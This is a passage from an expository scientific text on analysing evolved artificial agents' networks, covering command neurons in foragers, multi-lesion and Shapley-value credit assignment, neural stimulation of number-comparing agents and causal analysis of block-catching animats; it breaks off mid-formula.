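Before developing the information measures for agents that categorize by an XOR rule, Eytan Ruppin's group evolved foragers in which a single unit switches the agent between two ways of behaving. Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (1999), in *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, call this unit a command neuron, after cells in crayfish, sea slugs and other animals whose firing controls a whole pattern of behaviour. They recorded the unit and also took control of it, whereas the researchers who measured $R$ took control of nodes only to find idle ones.

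### The foragers

*Evolutionary Autonomous Agents* (Ruppin, 2001) describes a typical experiment. The world is a 30-by-30 grid of cells surrounded by walls. It contains 250 poison items, which can be anywhere, and 30 food items, all in a 10-by-11 zone in the southwest corner. The agent starts at a random place and lives for 150 steps. At each step it can either move forward, turn 90 degrees left or right, or try to eat. Its fitness is the food it eats minus the poison it eats, divided by the amount of food available, so the maximum is 1.

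The agent has four probes that detect walls and items in its own cell and the three cells just ahead, but they can't distinguish food from poison. A fifth probe can, but only for an item directly under the agent, and it gives a random reading when nothing is there. Some agents also have a sensor for their absolute position on the grid, but they can't sense which way they are facing.

The network has 15 to 50 binary neurons, of which five are sensory and four drive the motors. Every neuron connects to every other, except that the sensory neurons take input only from the world. The genome lists the strength of each connection, so a network of $N$ neurons needs $N(N-5)$ numbers, or 150 for the smallest networks and 2,250 for the largest. Each population had 100 agents and evolved for 10,000 to 30,000 generations, starting from an average fitness of about −0.05.

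Successful agents without a position sensor alternate between two modes. In exploration mode they walk straight, turn at walls and ignore anything to the side. In grazing mode they turn towards items on either side and stay in a small area. They explore mostly outside the food zone and graze almost always inside it. Either strategy alone scores close to zero, because an agent that only walks straight crosses the grid quickly but misses most of the food, and one that inspects every item spends its life among the poison.

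### Finding the switch

To find what controls the alternation, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues defined numerical measures of the two modes and then clamped neurons one at a time, holding each at a fixed value while the agent acted. In successful agents, one neuron controlled the mode. The agent explored when this neuron was held on and grazed when it was held off, wherever the agent was on the grid.

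When the command neuron is on, it adds a fixed input to the motor neurons, so the same sensor readings lead to different movement. If that input inhibits turning, for instance, an item on the left that would have made a grazing agent turn no longer does so. The timing of this input matters, unlike in the four-unit agent, where unit C supplied a constant input.

In agents with a position sensor, the researchers recorded the command neuron's average activity in each cell of the grid over 5,000 lives. The neuron was off in and near the food zone and on elsewhere. It stayed off farther from the zone when the agent faced north or east, away from the southwest corner, so an agent that had just wandered out kept grazing for a while and was more likely to turn back.

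Together, the recordings and the clamping come close to a swap test. The neuron has only two values, so holding it on inside the food zone gives it the value it normally has outside, and the agent then behaves in a way that would suit the outside. The failure is also specific, because the agent can still tell food from poison whatever the experimenter does to the neurons between its sensors and motors. That ability relies on direct connections from sensors to motors, which evolved first. A stricter swap would change the neuron's value for a few steps at a time instead of a whole life, and measure the fitness lost.

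### Two ways to make the same map

The agents without a position sensor also had a command neuron. A map of its activity looked much the same, with the neuron off inside the food zone and increasingly active further away, even though these agents' sensors gave no information about their location.

The researchers moved the food zone to the middle of the northern wall to find out what drove the neuron. In agents with a position sensor, the map stayed where it was. These agents kept grazing in the southwest corner, which no longer had extra food, and their scores fell almost to zero. The map moved with the food in agents without the sensor, and they did as well as before. They could even cope with two food zones, although they had evolved with one. They grazed in the first until food became scarce, explored, and then grazed in the second.

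These agents used a short-term memory of eating. Food exists only in the food zone, so an agent that has just eaten must be there. Eating switches the command neuron off. At each later step, fluctuating input from the rest of the network has some chance of switching it back on, and a strong connection to itself then keeps it on until the next meal. The silent periods roughly fit an exponential distribution with a rate of 0.26 per step, after one step in which the neuron can't fire. That predicts an average silence of $1 + 1/0.26 \approx 4.85$ steps, and the observed average was 4.74.

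In 1996, Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada found a location-dependent unit in a real robot that had evolved to navigate home. According to Aharonov-Barki and colleagues, the unit's activity depended on both the robot's location and its orientation. Ruppin adds that most of the robot's internal units had distributed functions that depended on earlier states, but that one played a major part in planning the robot's path. The foragers show why mapping a unit's activity by location reveals little about how the unit gets its value. The unit may read the location from a sensor or respond to something that usually happens there, and the map looks the same in both cases until an experimenter moves the food.

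### Does the neuron represent the food zone?

For the agents with a position sensor, the corner and the food always occurred together during evolution, just as the sand floor and the reward on the left did in the T-shaped maze. When the food is moved, the neuron responds to the corner rather than the food. This result can be described in two ways. The neuron may represent the corner correctly, while the agent's response to being there is outdated. Or the neuron may represent being among food, in which case it is now wrong. Further swaps can't show which description is correct, because both predict the same behaviour.

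The history of selection gives some support to the second description, because grazing in the corner raised fitness only when food was there. But selection also favoured tracking the corner as the means of finding food, so the history isn't decisive without a theory of function to determine which of the two counts. The experiment does establish a link between the neuron's value and the agent's mistake. The neuron is off, as it would be among food, and the agent grazes where there is little to eat.

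In the agents that rely on memory, the candidate features are the food zone and the time since the last meal. In one of these agents, the researchers disconnected the command neuron from its normal control and set its value with a simple rule, while the rest of the network ran as usual. Under the rule, the neuron always switches off after a meal. At each later step, it switches back on with probability $p$ if the agent senses a wall and $q$ if it doesn't. The best version of the rule, with $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.1$, scored 0.39. The best evolved agent scored 0.42, and its command neuron behaved roughly as if $p$ were 0.51 and $q$ were 0.08.

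The rule ties the neuron's state to meals and walls and to nothing else. Since the agent loses so little, the neuron can apparently perform most of its function without any other information about the food zone. The comparison slightly favors the rule, because the researchers searched for the best values of $p$ and $q$. It also lacks a baseline. To measure the neuron's adaptive contribution, an experimenter would switch it on and off for periods of the usual lengths, but at times unrelated to meals, and subtract the resulting score from 0.42.

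An experimenter could also use the memory's natural errors. An agent that goes too long without finding food will start exploring while it is still inside the food zone. The neuron's state then correctly reflects the time since the last meal but wrongly indicates that the agent is outside the zone. If switching the neuron off at those moments raised the agent's score, that would be evidence that the agent needs the neuron to match the zone and that the time since eating is an imperfect substitute.

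### Why removing one unit misleads

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues took one memory-driven agent with a simple network and clamped the neurons between its sensors and motors, one at a time, to their average activity. Only clamping the command neuron significantly reduced fitness.

Most of the other neurons help to set how easily neurons fire, and their combined activity supplies the fluctuations that switch the command neuron back on. Clamping only one of them makes it look idle, because enough of the others remain for the memory to work. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) describes a similar difficulty throughout biology, where most experiments disturb one element at a time and often find little effect.

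The extreme case has two units, J and K, either of which is enough for the agent to perform perfectly. Let performance be 1 when at least one of them works and 0 when neither does. Removing either unit alone leaves performance at 1, while removing both reduces it to 0. A table of single lesions would give each unit a score of 0 for its effect on performance, and anyone relying on those scores would wrongly predict that the agent can do without both.

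The obvious remedy is to remove units in combination, but a network of 10 units has 1,024 combinations, and one of 50 has more than $10^{15}$. In *Who Does What?*, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin (2000) therefore introduced an algorithm that measures each unit's contribution from a small set of lesions and predicts the damage from new combinations. In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (2003), members of Ruppin's group argue that even simple neuronal systems call for a more rigorous analysis with multiple lesions.

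A useful check on these methods is whether they predict the effects of new lesions. According to Ruppin, a version with one contribution per unit did so accurately for multiple lesions in the foragers. It failed on more complex controllers, for which the group had to add contributions for particular combinations of units.

One can easily construct a network whose performance cannot be predicted by assigning each unit a single contribution. Suppose the agent performs if J and K both work, or if L and M both work, but not with a mixed pair such as J and L or K and M. A method that adds up the contributions of the surviving units and predicts better performance for a higher total must give J and K a higher total than K and M, so J's contribution must be larger than M's. It must also give L and M a higher total than J and L, so M's contribution must be larger than J's. No set of contributions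 can satisfy both requirements.

### Dividing the credit

Keinan, Hilgetag and colleagues (2004), in *Causal localization of neural function*, use the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides a group's winnings among its members. Imagine starting with every unit removed and restoring them one at a time. Each unit gets credit for the improvement when it comes back. Since that improvement depends on which units are already working, the Shapley value is the average over every possible order:

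$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq U \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

Here $U$ is the set of all $n$ units, $T$ is a set of units that are already working, and $v(T)$ is the agent's performance with only those units intact. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in $T$ come before unit $i$.

For J and K there are two orders. If J comes back first, performance rises from 0 to 1, so J gets a credit of 1, and K then gets 0. If K comes back first, the credits are reversed. The average for each is

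$$\phi_J = \phi_K = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The two values add up to 1, the whole of the agent's performance, whereas the single lesions added up to 0.

A value of one half doesn't show how the units work together, however. Two units that are both necessary would also get one half each, because whichever came back second would get all the credit. So would two units that each did half the work independently. To distinguish these cases, one can calculate the interaction, which is the effect of having both units minus the sum of what each achieves alone:

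$$I_{JK} = v(\{J,K\}) - v(\{J\}) - v(\{K\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

| How J and K work together | Loss without J | Loss without K | Loss without both | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Each does half | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | +1 |

The method in *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* quantifies interactions as well as individual contributions. In *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2006) apply the Shapley value to the networks that control agents.

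None of this shows whether a unit matters because of what it tracks. In the four-unit agent, unit A stores the side of the food, and unit D only has to stay above zero. With lesions that set units to zero, the agent scores 0.9 if A, C and D all work, 0.5 if only A is missing and 0 if C or D is missing. Restoring A therefore raises the score only when C and D have already been restored, which happens in a third of the orders, so A's Shapley value is $0.4/3 \approx 0.13$. Restoring D adds 0.9 if it is the last of the three and 0.5 if it comes after C but before A, so its value is $0.9/3 + 0.5/6 \approx 0.38$. The calculation is fair in the game-theoretic sense, but it gives D almost three times as much credit as A.

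Shuffling the units' values instead of setting them to zero reverses the ranking. Shuffling A lowers the score whatever happens to the other three units, and shuffling the others never lowers it, so A gets the entire 0.4. The Shapley value accounts for redundant units, but it still depends on what the chosen lesion measures.

### Zeroing connections and permuting them

*Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (Park, 2026) shows how much the kind of lesion can matter in a larger evolved agent. Park compressed the connectome, or neural wiring diagram, of an adult fruit fly to 512 groups of cells plus 1,000 cells of a type involved in learning, then evolved agents with this network to forage among patches of nutritious, neutral and sometimes toxic food. Other populations started from networks with randomized wiring. Evolution ran for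 600 generations in each of four versions of the world.

Park tested whether the evolved agents used their interior connections or relied only on the connections leaving the sensory cells and those arriving at the cells that control movement. Setting the interior weights to zero reduced fitness by 18 to 23%. Randomly permuting the same weights among the interior connections reduced it by 46 to 55%.

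The agents keep about four-fifths of their fitness with no interior connections at all, so it would be odd to conclude from the larger figure that the interior accounts for half of it. The extra damage from permuting the connections probably comes from misleading signals. Zeroing the connections removes some guidance, but permuting them can also push the agent in the wrong direction. In the four-unit agent, however, zeroing C or D was disastrous and shuffling them did no harm, so neither method is always less damaging.

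Permuting connections also differs from the shuffle test because it changes the wiring, so the units may then take combinations of values they never had before. The fitness lost therefore does not measure how much the agents gain from having any unit match a feature of the world.

Park concludes that the evolved agents are sensitive to their interior wiring, so they do not rely only on the connections at the two ends. Park does not conclude that the task requires interior computation, since some other agent might manage with a simpler reflex. Park also detected no difference in these losses between the fly-based networks and the randomized ones, so the sensitivity is not specific to the fly's wiring. The paper acknowledges that the test used stored samples of the evolved populations that, because of an indexing error, were not the fittest agents.

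Another experiment in the same paper includes a control that lesion studies often need. In the fly's network, almost none of the output from the smell receptors goes directly to the cells that control movement. When Park rewired the starting network so that about 10% did, the populations evolved a fitness about 0.61 higher. To check whether rewiring in general could explain the increase, a sham treatment made the same number of changes at the same boundary without creating direct routes from smell to movement. It changed fitness by only 0.007. A lesion study can do the same by comparing the effect of removing a chosen connection with the effect of removing others of similar strength.

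### Wheeler's two threats

All of these methods try to assign causes to parts of a network. The philosopher Michael Wheeler asks whether evolved agents allow it. Wheeler (2005), in *Friends Reunited?*, describes two threats that evolutionary robotics poses to explanations in terms of inner representations:

- Nontrivial causal spread: factors outside the nervous system account for the kind of flexible, adaptive behaviour that people normally attribute to representations.
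- Continuous reciprocal causation: the parts that together produce the behaviour make contributions that depend heavily on context and keep changing over time.

Wheeler thinks that defenders of representation can resist the threat from causal spread, but that continuous reciprocal causation is a "stern test" for them.

The foragers are a clear case of causal spread. The memory-driven agents run on a deterministic network, so the randomness in their memory comes from the scattered items and the random readings of the fifth probe. When Aharonov-Barki and colleagues removed all the poison, which should have made the task easier, the agents' performance fell by 10%, and the command neuron's activity no longer rose steadily with the time since the last meal. The agents had evolved to use the poison as a source of noise, so part of their memory mechanism is outside their bodies.

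Even so, the command neuron determines whether the agent explores or grazes. A unit's value can depend on the environment and still have a distinct effect on behaviour because of what it tracks. *Genic representation* (1999) takes a related approach by analogy with genes, which shape an organism only together with many other factors. It appeals to the normal ecological context to balance this complex interaction of causes. On that view, removing the poison takes the forager out of the setting in which its neuron normally functions.

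Causal spread would count more strongly against a representation in the network if swapping internal states did not affect the flexible behaviour but changing the agent's position or surroundings did. The maze agent that stored a cue by walking along a wall is an example. Such a result would still leave open whether the agent's position could count as a representation.

Continuous reciprocal causation is harder to test because large interactions between lesions don't establish it. J and K have the strongest possible negative interaction, yet neither has to affect the other. A loop connecting two units doesn't establish it either, since nearly every pair in the foragers is connected that way. Continuous reciprocal causation is a serious threat only if a unit's contribution changes so much with the time and the state of the other units that it has no stable role. An experimenter could look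 for this by clamping a unit for a few steps at many different moments and checking whether the effect on behaviour keeps changing.

By this standard, the command neuron is evidence against the threat, at least for these agents. Clamping it had the same easily described effect wherever the agent was. Assigning each unit a single contribution also gave successful predictions, which would be unlikely if each unit's importance depended strongly on which others were working. But the command neuron's timing depends on the joint activity of many other neurons. Treating them as a single unit helps in understanding the switch, but Aharonov-Barki and colleagues warn that actually replacing them with one would not work. So the command neuron's effect is easier to separate from the rest of the network than the process that sets its value.

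Other evolved networks give more support to Wheeler's worry. When the food zone was in the middle of the grid, agents evolved that walked in diagonals and also seemed to switch between modes, but no single neuron was responsible for the switch. Ruppin describes networks of only five neurons, evolved to produce the rhythm of walking, that researchers could not divide into parts with separate functions. Pöyhönen used a simple genetic algorithm to show that evolution can produce designs without the separate functional parts that mechanistic explanations require.

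Not all of these examples establish reciprocal causation. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues suggest, as a possibility for further study, that the agents that walk in diagonals may have several command neurons. If clamping two or three neurons together reliably switched the mode, the group would have a separable role even though no single neuron in it did. Wheeler's threat would be much more convincing if every group that switched the mode at one moment failed to do so at another, and only clamping almost the entire network had a consistent effect.

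An experimenter could also test the loop between the command neuron and the neurons that drive it. Sangati and Hofmann replaced an agent's partner with a recording, and the same can be done inside a network. The command neuron would control the motors as usual, but the other internal neurons would receive a recording of its activity from a different life, with meals at different times. If the command neuron still switched off after each meal and came back on about five steps later, its memory would not depend on a continuing exchange with those neurons. If the silent periods became erratic, the loop as a whole would hold the memory, and the experimenter would have to swap the states of all its neurons together.

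## Agents that compare quantities: stimulating single units

The foragers' command neuron is either on or off, so an experimenter has only one other value to try. In most evolved networks, units take a continuous range of values, and the experimenter has to decide which value to impose. A group at the University of Padua met this problem while studying number. Zorzi (2017) notes in *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* that many researchers interpret the sensitivity of infants and animals to quantity as evidence of an evolved capacity. The group evolved simulated foragers that could gain by comparing amounts of food, then looked for the units that represented those amounts.

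Hope, Stoianov and Zorzi (2006), in *Searching for Emergent Representations in Evolved Dynamical Systems*, reported foragers with recurrent networks that could "go for more", choosing the larger of two food values about as well as animals do. They looked for single units that conveyed quantity through their average activity, and one unit passed their "representation test". It represented quantity by inverse accumulation, so its average activity fell as the quantity rose.

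A falling average shows that a unit tracks quantity, but not that the agent uses it. Unit B in the four-unit agent also tracked something but had no effect on behaviour. To show that the agent uses a unit, an experimenter has to change the unit's value and predict what the agent will do. Hope (2008) developed a method for this in his doctoral thesis, *On the Structure of Semantic Number Knowledge*. In *Through Neural Stimulation to Behavior Manipulation*, Stoianov and Zorzi (2010) compare the method to the techniques neuroscientists use to stimulate brain cells.

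### Foragers that go for more

The thesis describes a world of 100 by 100 cells whose opposite edges join. Each cell holds 0 to 9 berries, and new berries grow at random to keep the total at least at 80% of its starting value. An agent senses the cell it is in and the three cells directly ahead. It can turn left, turn right, move forward or eat.

Nine binary sensor units report on each of the four cells. If a cell contains five berries, five of its nine units switch on, and which five is random. No sensor unit therefore stands for a particular number. The sensors connect to the motors only through a layer of hidden units, which started at 10 and grew to between 23 and 26 as the agents evolved. At each step, a hidden unit's new value is halfway between its old value and its response to its current inputs:

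$$u_i(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,u_i(t-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\Big(\sum_j w_{ji}\,u_j(t-1)\Big)$$

Here $u_i$ is the unit's activity, and $w_{ji}$ and $\sigma$ have the same meaning as in the equation for continuous-time recurrent networks.

An agent's fitness was the amount of food it had collected divided by its age. The algorithm repeatedly picked two of the 200 agents at random and replaced the less fit one with a mutated mixture of both. After about 10 million replacements, the agents were collecting close to 5 berries per move.

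Hope then tested each agent in a world of nine cells, adapting an experiment on salamanders. The agent started in the centre, with food in the top left and top right corners, and could move only onto one of those two cells. He ran 50 trials for each of the 72 ordered pairs of different quantities from 1 to 9. The population split into two groups. One group performed at about chance level, and many of its members went right every time. The other group clearly chose the larger quantity more often.

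He studied the most accurate agent more closely. It made more errors as the smaller quantity increased (the size effect) and fewer as the difference between the two quantities increased (the distance effect). It also took longer to choose between quantities that were close together, as people do. Stoianov and Zorzi regard these as the key trends in how humans and animals compare numbers. This similarity makes the agent interesting as a model but doesn't show how it stores the quantities.

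### Two analyses that stop short

Before analyzing the number agent, Hope tried his method on a simpler case, a new version of Beer's agent that catches one shape and avoids another. The new agent has seven hidden units and catches circles but avoids squares. The objects vary in size and the squares also vary in rotation, so the agent cannot reliably tell circles from squares by width alone. It responded correctly to all 100 objects in one set and to more than 98% of the objects in 100 other sets. Its movements looked similar for both shapes until about step 90, when it began to approach circles and retreat from squares.

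The first of two established analyses was principal components analysis, which finds combinations of units that account for most of the variation in a network's activity. Three combinations accounted for 88% of the variation. The third differed sharply between circles and squares at about the time the agent's movements diverged, so it could be taken for the agent's knowledge of shape.

Hope thought this reasoning was circular, because he had first picked out a decision point and then used it to interpret the activity. For each component, he compared the difference between circle and square trials with the difference in the agent's movement. The first two components each accounted for about a third of the variation in movement, and the third accounted for only 2%. The analysis also didn't narrow the search much, since six of the seven hidden units were significantly correlated with the third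 component.

For the second analysis, Hope calculated each unit's Shapley value by removing units in all 128 combinations, fixing each removed unit at its average instead of zero. Five of the seven units contributed substantially. Unit 2, which correlated at −0.88 with the supposedly important third component, contributed little.

This analysis at least measured causes, but it could not show what any unit's activity meant. A researcher would still have to judge by eye, from plots of five units, whether the differences in activity between circle and square trials amounted to a representation.

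### Making the agent treat squares as circles

Hope's own method starts from a prediction. If certain hidden units represent shape, an experimenter who knows their values for each shape should be able to make the agent catch squares and avoid circles. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the agent normally through 100 trials, half with circles and half with squares, and record every hidden unit at every step.
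2. Calculate two averages for each unit, one over all the steps in circle trials and one over all the steps in square trials.
3. Choose a set of units and repeat the same trials. When a square falls, hold each chosen unit at its circle average throughout the trial. When a circle falls, hold it at its square average. Let the other units vary freely.
4. Record whether the agent catches or avoids each object.
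5. Repeat this for all 128 possible sets of units.

With the best set, which contained every hidden unit except unit 2, the agent was wrong in all 100 trials. This is much stronger evidence than a large drop in performance in a lesion test. An agent that could no longer catch anything would still be right about the squares, and one that caught everything would be right about the circles, so either would be wrong in only half the trials. An agent that is wrong every time must still distinguish the two kinds of trial and respond to each in the opposite way.

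An agent choosing at random would almost never make 100 errors in 100 trials, so the search through 128 sets is unlikely to have produced this result by luck. Leaving unit 1 free as well reduced the errors only to 96%. Unit 1 had almost the same average for both shapes, and Hope suggests that holding it fixed mainly removed variation that interfered with the agent. Holding all seven units, including unit 2, gave 88% errors. He thinks unit 2 helps guide the agent's movement rather than storing the shape, and that direct connections from the sensors to the motors do most of the steering.

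The result challenges the idea that agents evolved for this kind of task have no internal states that stand for shape. It does not overturn Beer's conclusion about his own agent, which had a different network. Hope says he did not attempt an exact replication.

It is also uncertain whether the units represent the shape or the action. In the recorded trials the agent caught every circle and avoided every square, so a unit that stored "approach" would have had the same averages as one that stored "circle", and forcing its value would also have reversed the agent's behaviour. In addition, the averages cover the whole trial, including the time after the agent has moved under a circle or away from a square. Its sensors then receive different inputs, so part of the difference between the averages may result from the choice the agent has already made.

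A stricter test would take the averages only from the steps before the agent's movements diverge, force the units during those steps, and then release them. If the agent still made the wrong choice, differences that arise after the choice could not explain the result. The errors the agent makes when its units are not forced would also help show whether the units track the object's shape or the agent's action. It made fewer than 200 errors in the 10,000 trials of the other sets, but even a few dozen would be enough for this comparison.

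### Stimulating the number agent

The number agent had 25 hidden units, and each could relate to quantity in more than one way. Hope allowed five options for each unit: leave it free, or hold it at its average value for a given amount of food on the right, amount on the left, signed difference between the two, or absolute difference. That gives $5^{25}$ combinations, about $3 \times 10^{17}$, which is far too many to test one by one, so he used a genetic algorithm to search for a combination that would control the agent.

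For these tests he removed the food. To simulate 3 berries on the left and 7 on the right, he held each unit assigned to the left-hand food at its average value for 3 berries on the left, and each unit assigned to the right-hand food at its average value for 7 berries on the right. He counted the choice as correct if the agent moved to the right-hand cell. Because there was no food to sense, a systematic preference for the larger simulated quantity had to come from the values he supplied. This is close to the misrepresentation required by Harding's third criterion.

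Hope then compared the agent's accuracy on each of the 72 pairs with its accuracy when the food was real. The best combination of units accounted for 59% of the variation in its accuracy with real food. Calculations based on the food values accounted for 74%. He took 74% as the realistic target and concluded that the combination captured about 80% of the food's influence on the agent's choices.

That figure is probably too generous. He searched for a combination that matched the agent's scores on the same 72 pairs he then used to judge the result, and in about four million rounds the search could have found one that fitted peculiarities of those scores. A fairer test would use half of the pairs for the search and the other half to measure the fit. Another would be to assign each pair the averages from a different, randomly chosen pair and rerun the whole search, to measure how good a fit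 it could find without correct information about quantity.

Nearly all of the ten units in the best combination had the same kind of tuning function, which is the curve relating a unit's average activity to a feature. Their averages rose or fell steadily, almost linearly, as the number of berries increased. Hope calls this a single unit accumulator code. The average activity of the unit that Hope and colleagues had singled out two years earlier falls as the number increases.

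Neuroscientists had found two kinds of number-sensitive neurons in monkeys. Some respond most strongly to a preferred number, such as four, and less to numbers on either side. Others fire steadily more or steadily less as the number of objects increases. Roitman, Brannon and Platt reported this second kind in 2007, in the lateral intraparietal cortex. The evolved units resemble the second kind, and Hope did not know of the 2007 study when he built the model.

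The resemblance is less surprising given the agent's sensors. The number of sensors switched on represents the quantity, and their positions are chosen at random. A hidden unit that gives all nine sensors about the same weight will therefore receive more input as the number rises, or less if the weights are negative. The agent gets something close to a count from its sensors without evolving a way to count. Hope recognizes that the result may depend on the details of the simulated world, and suggests repeating the work with different sensors, movements and kinds of food.

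### How a choice can look like a number

The steady tuning functions have another possible explanation, which the stimulation results do not rule out. Imagine an agent that always chooses the larger quantity, and a unit P that is 1 when the agent goes right and 0 when it goes left. P stores only the choice. But suppose an experimenter averages its activity over all the trials with $r$ berries on the right. The left-hand quantity can be any of the other eight numbers, and $r-1$ of them are smaller than $r$. The average is therefore

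$$\bar{P}(r) = \frac{r-1}{8}$$

which rises in a perfectly straight line from 0 when there is 1 berry to 1 when there are 9. A second unit, Q, with exactly the same activity, would have an average of $(9-l)/8$ for $l$ berries on the left. The tuning functions would suggest that P accumulates the food on the right and Q inversely accumulates the food on the left.

Stimulation would seem to confirm this. Suppose the agent goes right whenever P + Q is greater than 1. Normally the sum is 2 or 0. If the experimenter removes the food and holds both units at their averages, it becomes

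$$\frac{r-1}{8} + \frac{9-l}{8} = 1 + \frac{r-l}{8}$$

This is greater than 1 exactly when $r$ is greater than $l$, so the agent would choose the larger imaginary quantity every time. If its motors were slightly noisy, it would even make more mistakes when the quantities were close together. Yet neither unit ever stored a number. The averages contain information about quantity that no single value of P or Q contains, and the experimenter puts that information into the agent by forcing the units to take those averages.

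Some of the real agent's hidden units must carry information about the food, because the sensors connect to the motors only through the hidden units. The invented agent shows only that steady tuning and successful stimulation are not enough to identify which units carry the quantities and which carry the choice based on them.

An experimenter could test whether a unit stores a quantity or only the agent's choice by comparing trials that end in the same choice. If the agent goes right both with 2 on the left and 9 on the right and with 7 on the left and 9 on the right, a unit that stores only the choice will have the same value in both cases, while one that stores the left-hand quantity will have different values. In the swap test, the experimenter would then copy the unit's value from a single trial with 7 on the left into the same moment of a trial with 2 on the left. If the unit stores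 the quantity, this should make the agent slower or less accurate, as it is when the quantities really are close.

### Natural values and shared codes

This example also shows why the average can be a poor value to force on a unit. P, like unit A in the four-unit agent, never takes a value between its lowest and highest, so it never takes its average. A unit that rises and falls during a trial may pass through its average only briefly.

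Holding several units at their averages can also create a combination that never occurs naturally. Hope's circle-catching agent coped well with this, as its consistent errors show, but he notes that the stimulation reproduced the agent's choices better than the paths it took to reach them. He had given up information about timing to make the result easier to interpret, and suggests using rates of change or averages over shorter periods instead. A full swap would copy the unit's whole sequence of values from a matching trial.

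Stimulating one unit at a time can also miss a code that several units share, just as single lesions can miss redundant units. If three units each store which side has more food and the agent follows the majority, changing any one of them doesn't change the majority. Hope and colleagues would have missed such a code if their test depended on changing one unit at a time. The later method can find it because it changes units in groups. But a successful group can include units that contribute almost nothing to the code, like unit 1 in the circle-catching agent, so the experimenter should also leave out each unit in turn and check whether the result changes.

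### Does comparing quantities pay?

Stimulating a unit shows whether its value steers the agent's choice, but the two-part test also requires that this influence make the behaviour adaptive. Whether it does so in the number agent is surprisingly unclear, because evolution selected agents for the food they collected per time step. Many agents in the final population did not compare quantities. Hope explains that an agent can collect food at a high rate by choosing quickly instead of carefully. He chose which agent to analyze by its accuracy in the comparison task, which evolution had not directly selected for.

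Choosing carefully may help. Cells start with an average of 4.5 berries, and the total can fall to 80% of its starting value, or 3.6 per cell. An agent that ate whatever it found would therefore collect roughly 3.6 to 4.5 berries per move, somewhat less than the 5 that the evolved agents approached. But this comparison counts only moves, and turning, eating and hesitating between two cells also take time, which lowers the agent's fitness.

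To measure the benefit, an experimenter could return the accurate agent to the large grid and run the shuffle test on its quantity-tracking units. If the agent collected food at nearly the same rate during the test, it would gain little from those units in the world where it evolved, even if they steer its choices in the nine-cell world.

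## Block-catching agents: tracing the causes of an action

Lesion scores and the results of Hope's stimulation experiments are averages over many trials. A unit that is vital in one trial out of ten and irrelevant in the rest gets a low average, which doesn't show in which trial it mattered. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) start from a single movement instead. If an agent moved right at step 15, they ask which nodes in its network caused the movement by being on or off a moment earlier, and then what caused those nodes to be in that state.

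### Tasks that need different amounts of memory

The agents and tasks come from an earlier study, *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues, 2014), which varied the block-catching game to see how its difficulty affects the networks that evolve. The agent is three squares wide, with a sensor above each end and a blind spot one square wide between them. Its network is a deterministic Markov brain with at most eight binary nodes: two sensors, four hidden nodes and two motors.

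A block must be at least three squares wide to switch on both sensors at once. In Task 1 the agent has to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3, so a single reading with both sensors on is enough to identify a block it should avoid. It still needs memory to work out which way a block is moving, because that takes at least two readings. In Task 2 neither block can switch on both sensors, so the agent also needs memory to tell the blocks' sizes apart. In Task 4 it must combine readings from at least three steps. The researchers also ran Task 1 with one sensor disabled.

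| Task (2014) | Catch | Avoid | Average final score | Name in the 2019 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94.2% | Baseline |
| 1, with one sensor | 1 | 3 | 82.8% | One sensor |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94.0% | not used |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 82.9% | Hard task |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 79.5% | not used |

The 2014 study measured how integrated each network was, using a quantity from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. A group of nodes is integrated if every part of it both affects the rest and is affected by it, so that cutting the group in two anywhere would change what it does. Integration is zero in a network whose signals only flow forward, and in a single node that stores a value by feeding it back to itself.

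Integration was higher in tasks that required more memory. In Task 1, 13 of the 50 evolutionary runs ended with a perfect agent, and seven of those agents had no integrated group of nodes. In Task 2, only six of the 22 perfect agents had none. In Task 4, no agent scored 100%, but all eight agents above 90% had an integrated group. Disabling a sensor in Task 1 raised integration to about the level of Task 4. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that a complex environment favours integrated networks when an agent has few sensors and few nodes. This conclusion depends on the limit on nodes, because they accept that a network without integration could in principle solve any of the tasks with enough nodes and time.

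Integration is a property of a network, not of its actions, so it can't explain why an agent moved right at a particular step.

### Causal strength

To find the cause of a movement, the experimenter needs to know what the network would do from every possible state, including states it never enters during the task. The transition probability matrix is a table with a row for each possible current state and a column for each possible next state, and each entry is the probability of going from one to the other. Eight binary nodes have $2^8 = 256$ possible states. In a deterministic network, each row has a single 1 and 0s elsewhere. To find the direct causes of a movement, the experimenter needs only the part of the table with 64 rows for the states of the six sensor and hidden nodes and four columns for the states of the two motors.

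The measure of causal strength comes from Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *What Caused What?*. When the outcome is the state of a single node, the measure is

$$\alpha(x_{t-1}, y_t) = \log_2 \frac{\pi(x_{t-1} \mid y_t)}{\pi(x_{t-1})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the outcome, such as a motor being on at step $t$. The candidate cause, $x_{t-1}$, is a set of one or more nodes in the states they actually had one step earlier. The denominator, $\pi(x_{t-1})$, is the probability of those states if every previous state of the network is equally likely, which is $1/2^k$ for a candidate with $k$ binary nodes. The numerator is their probability given the outcome. The strength $\alpha$ is in bits and is positive if the outcome makes the candidate more probable.

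The actual cause is the candidate with the highest positive $\alpha$. If a smaller set of nodes has the same $\alpha$ as a larger set that contains it, the smaller one is the cause.

The two motors can also have a joint cause, over and above the cause of each. In that case the measure becomes

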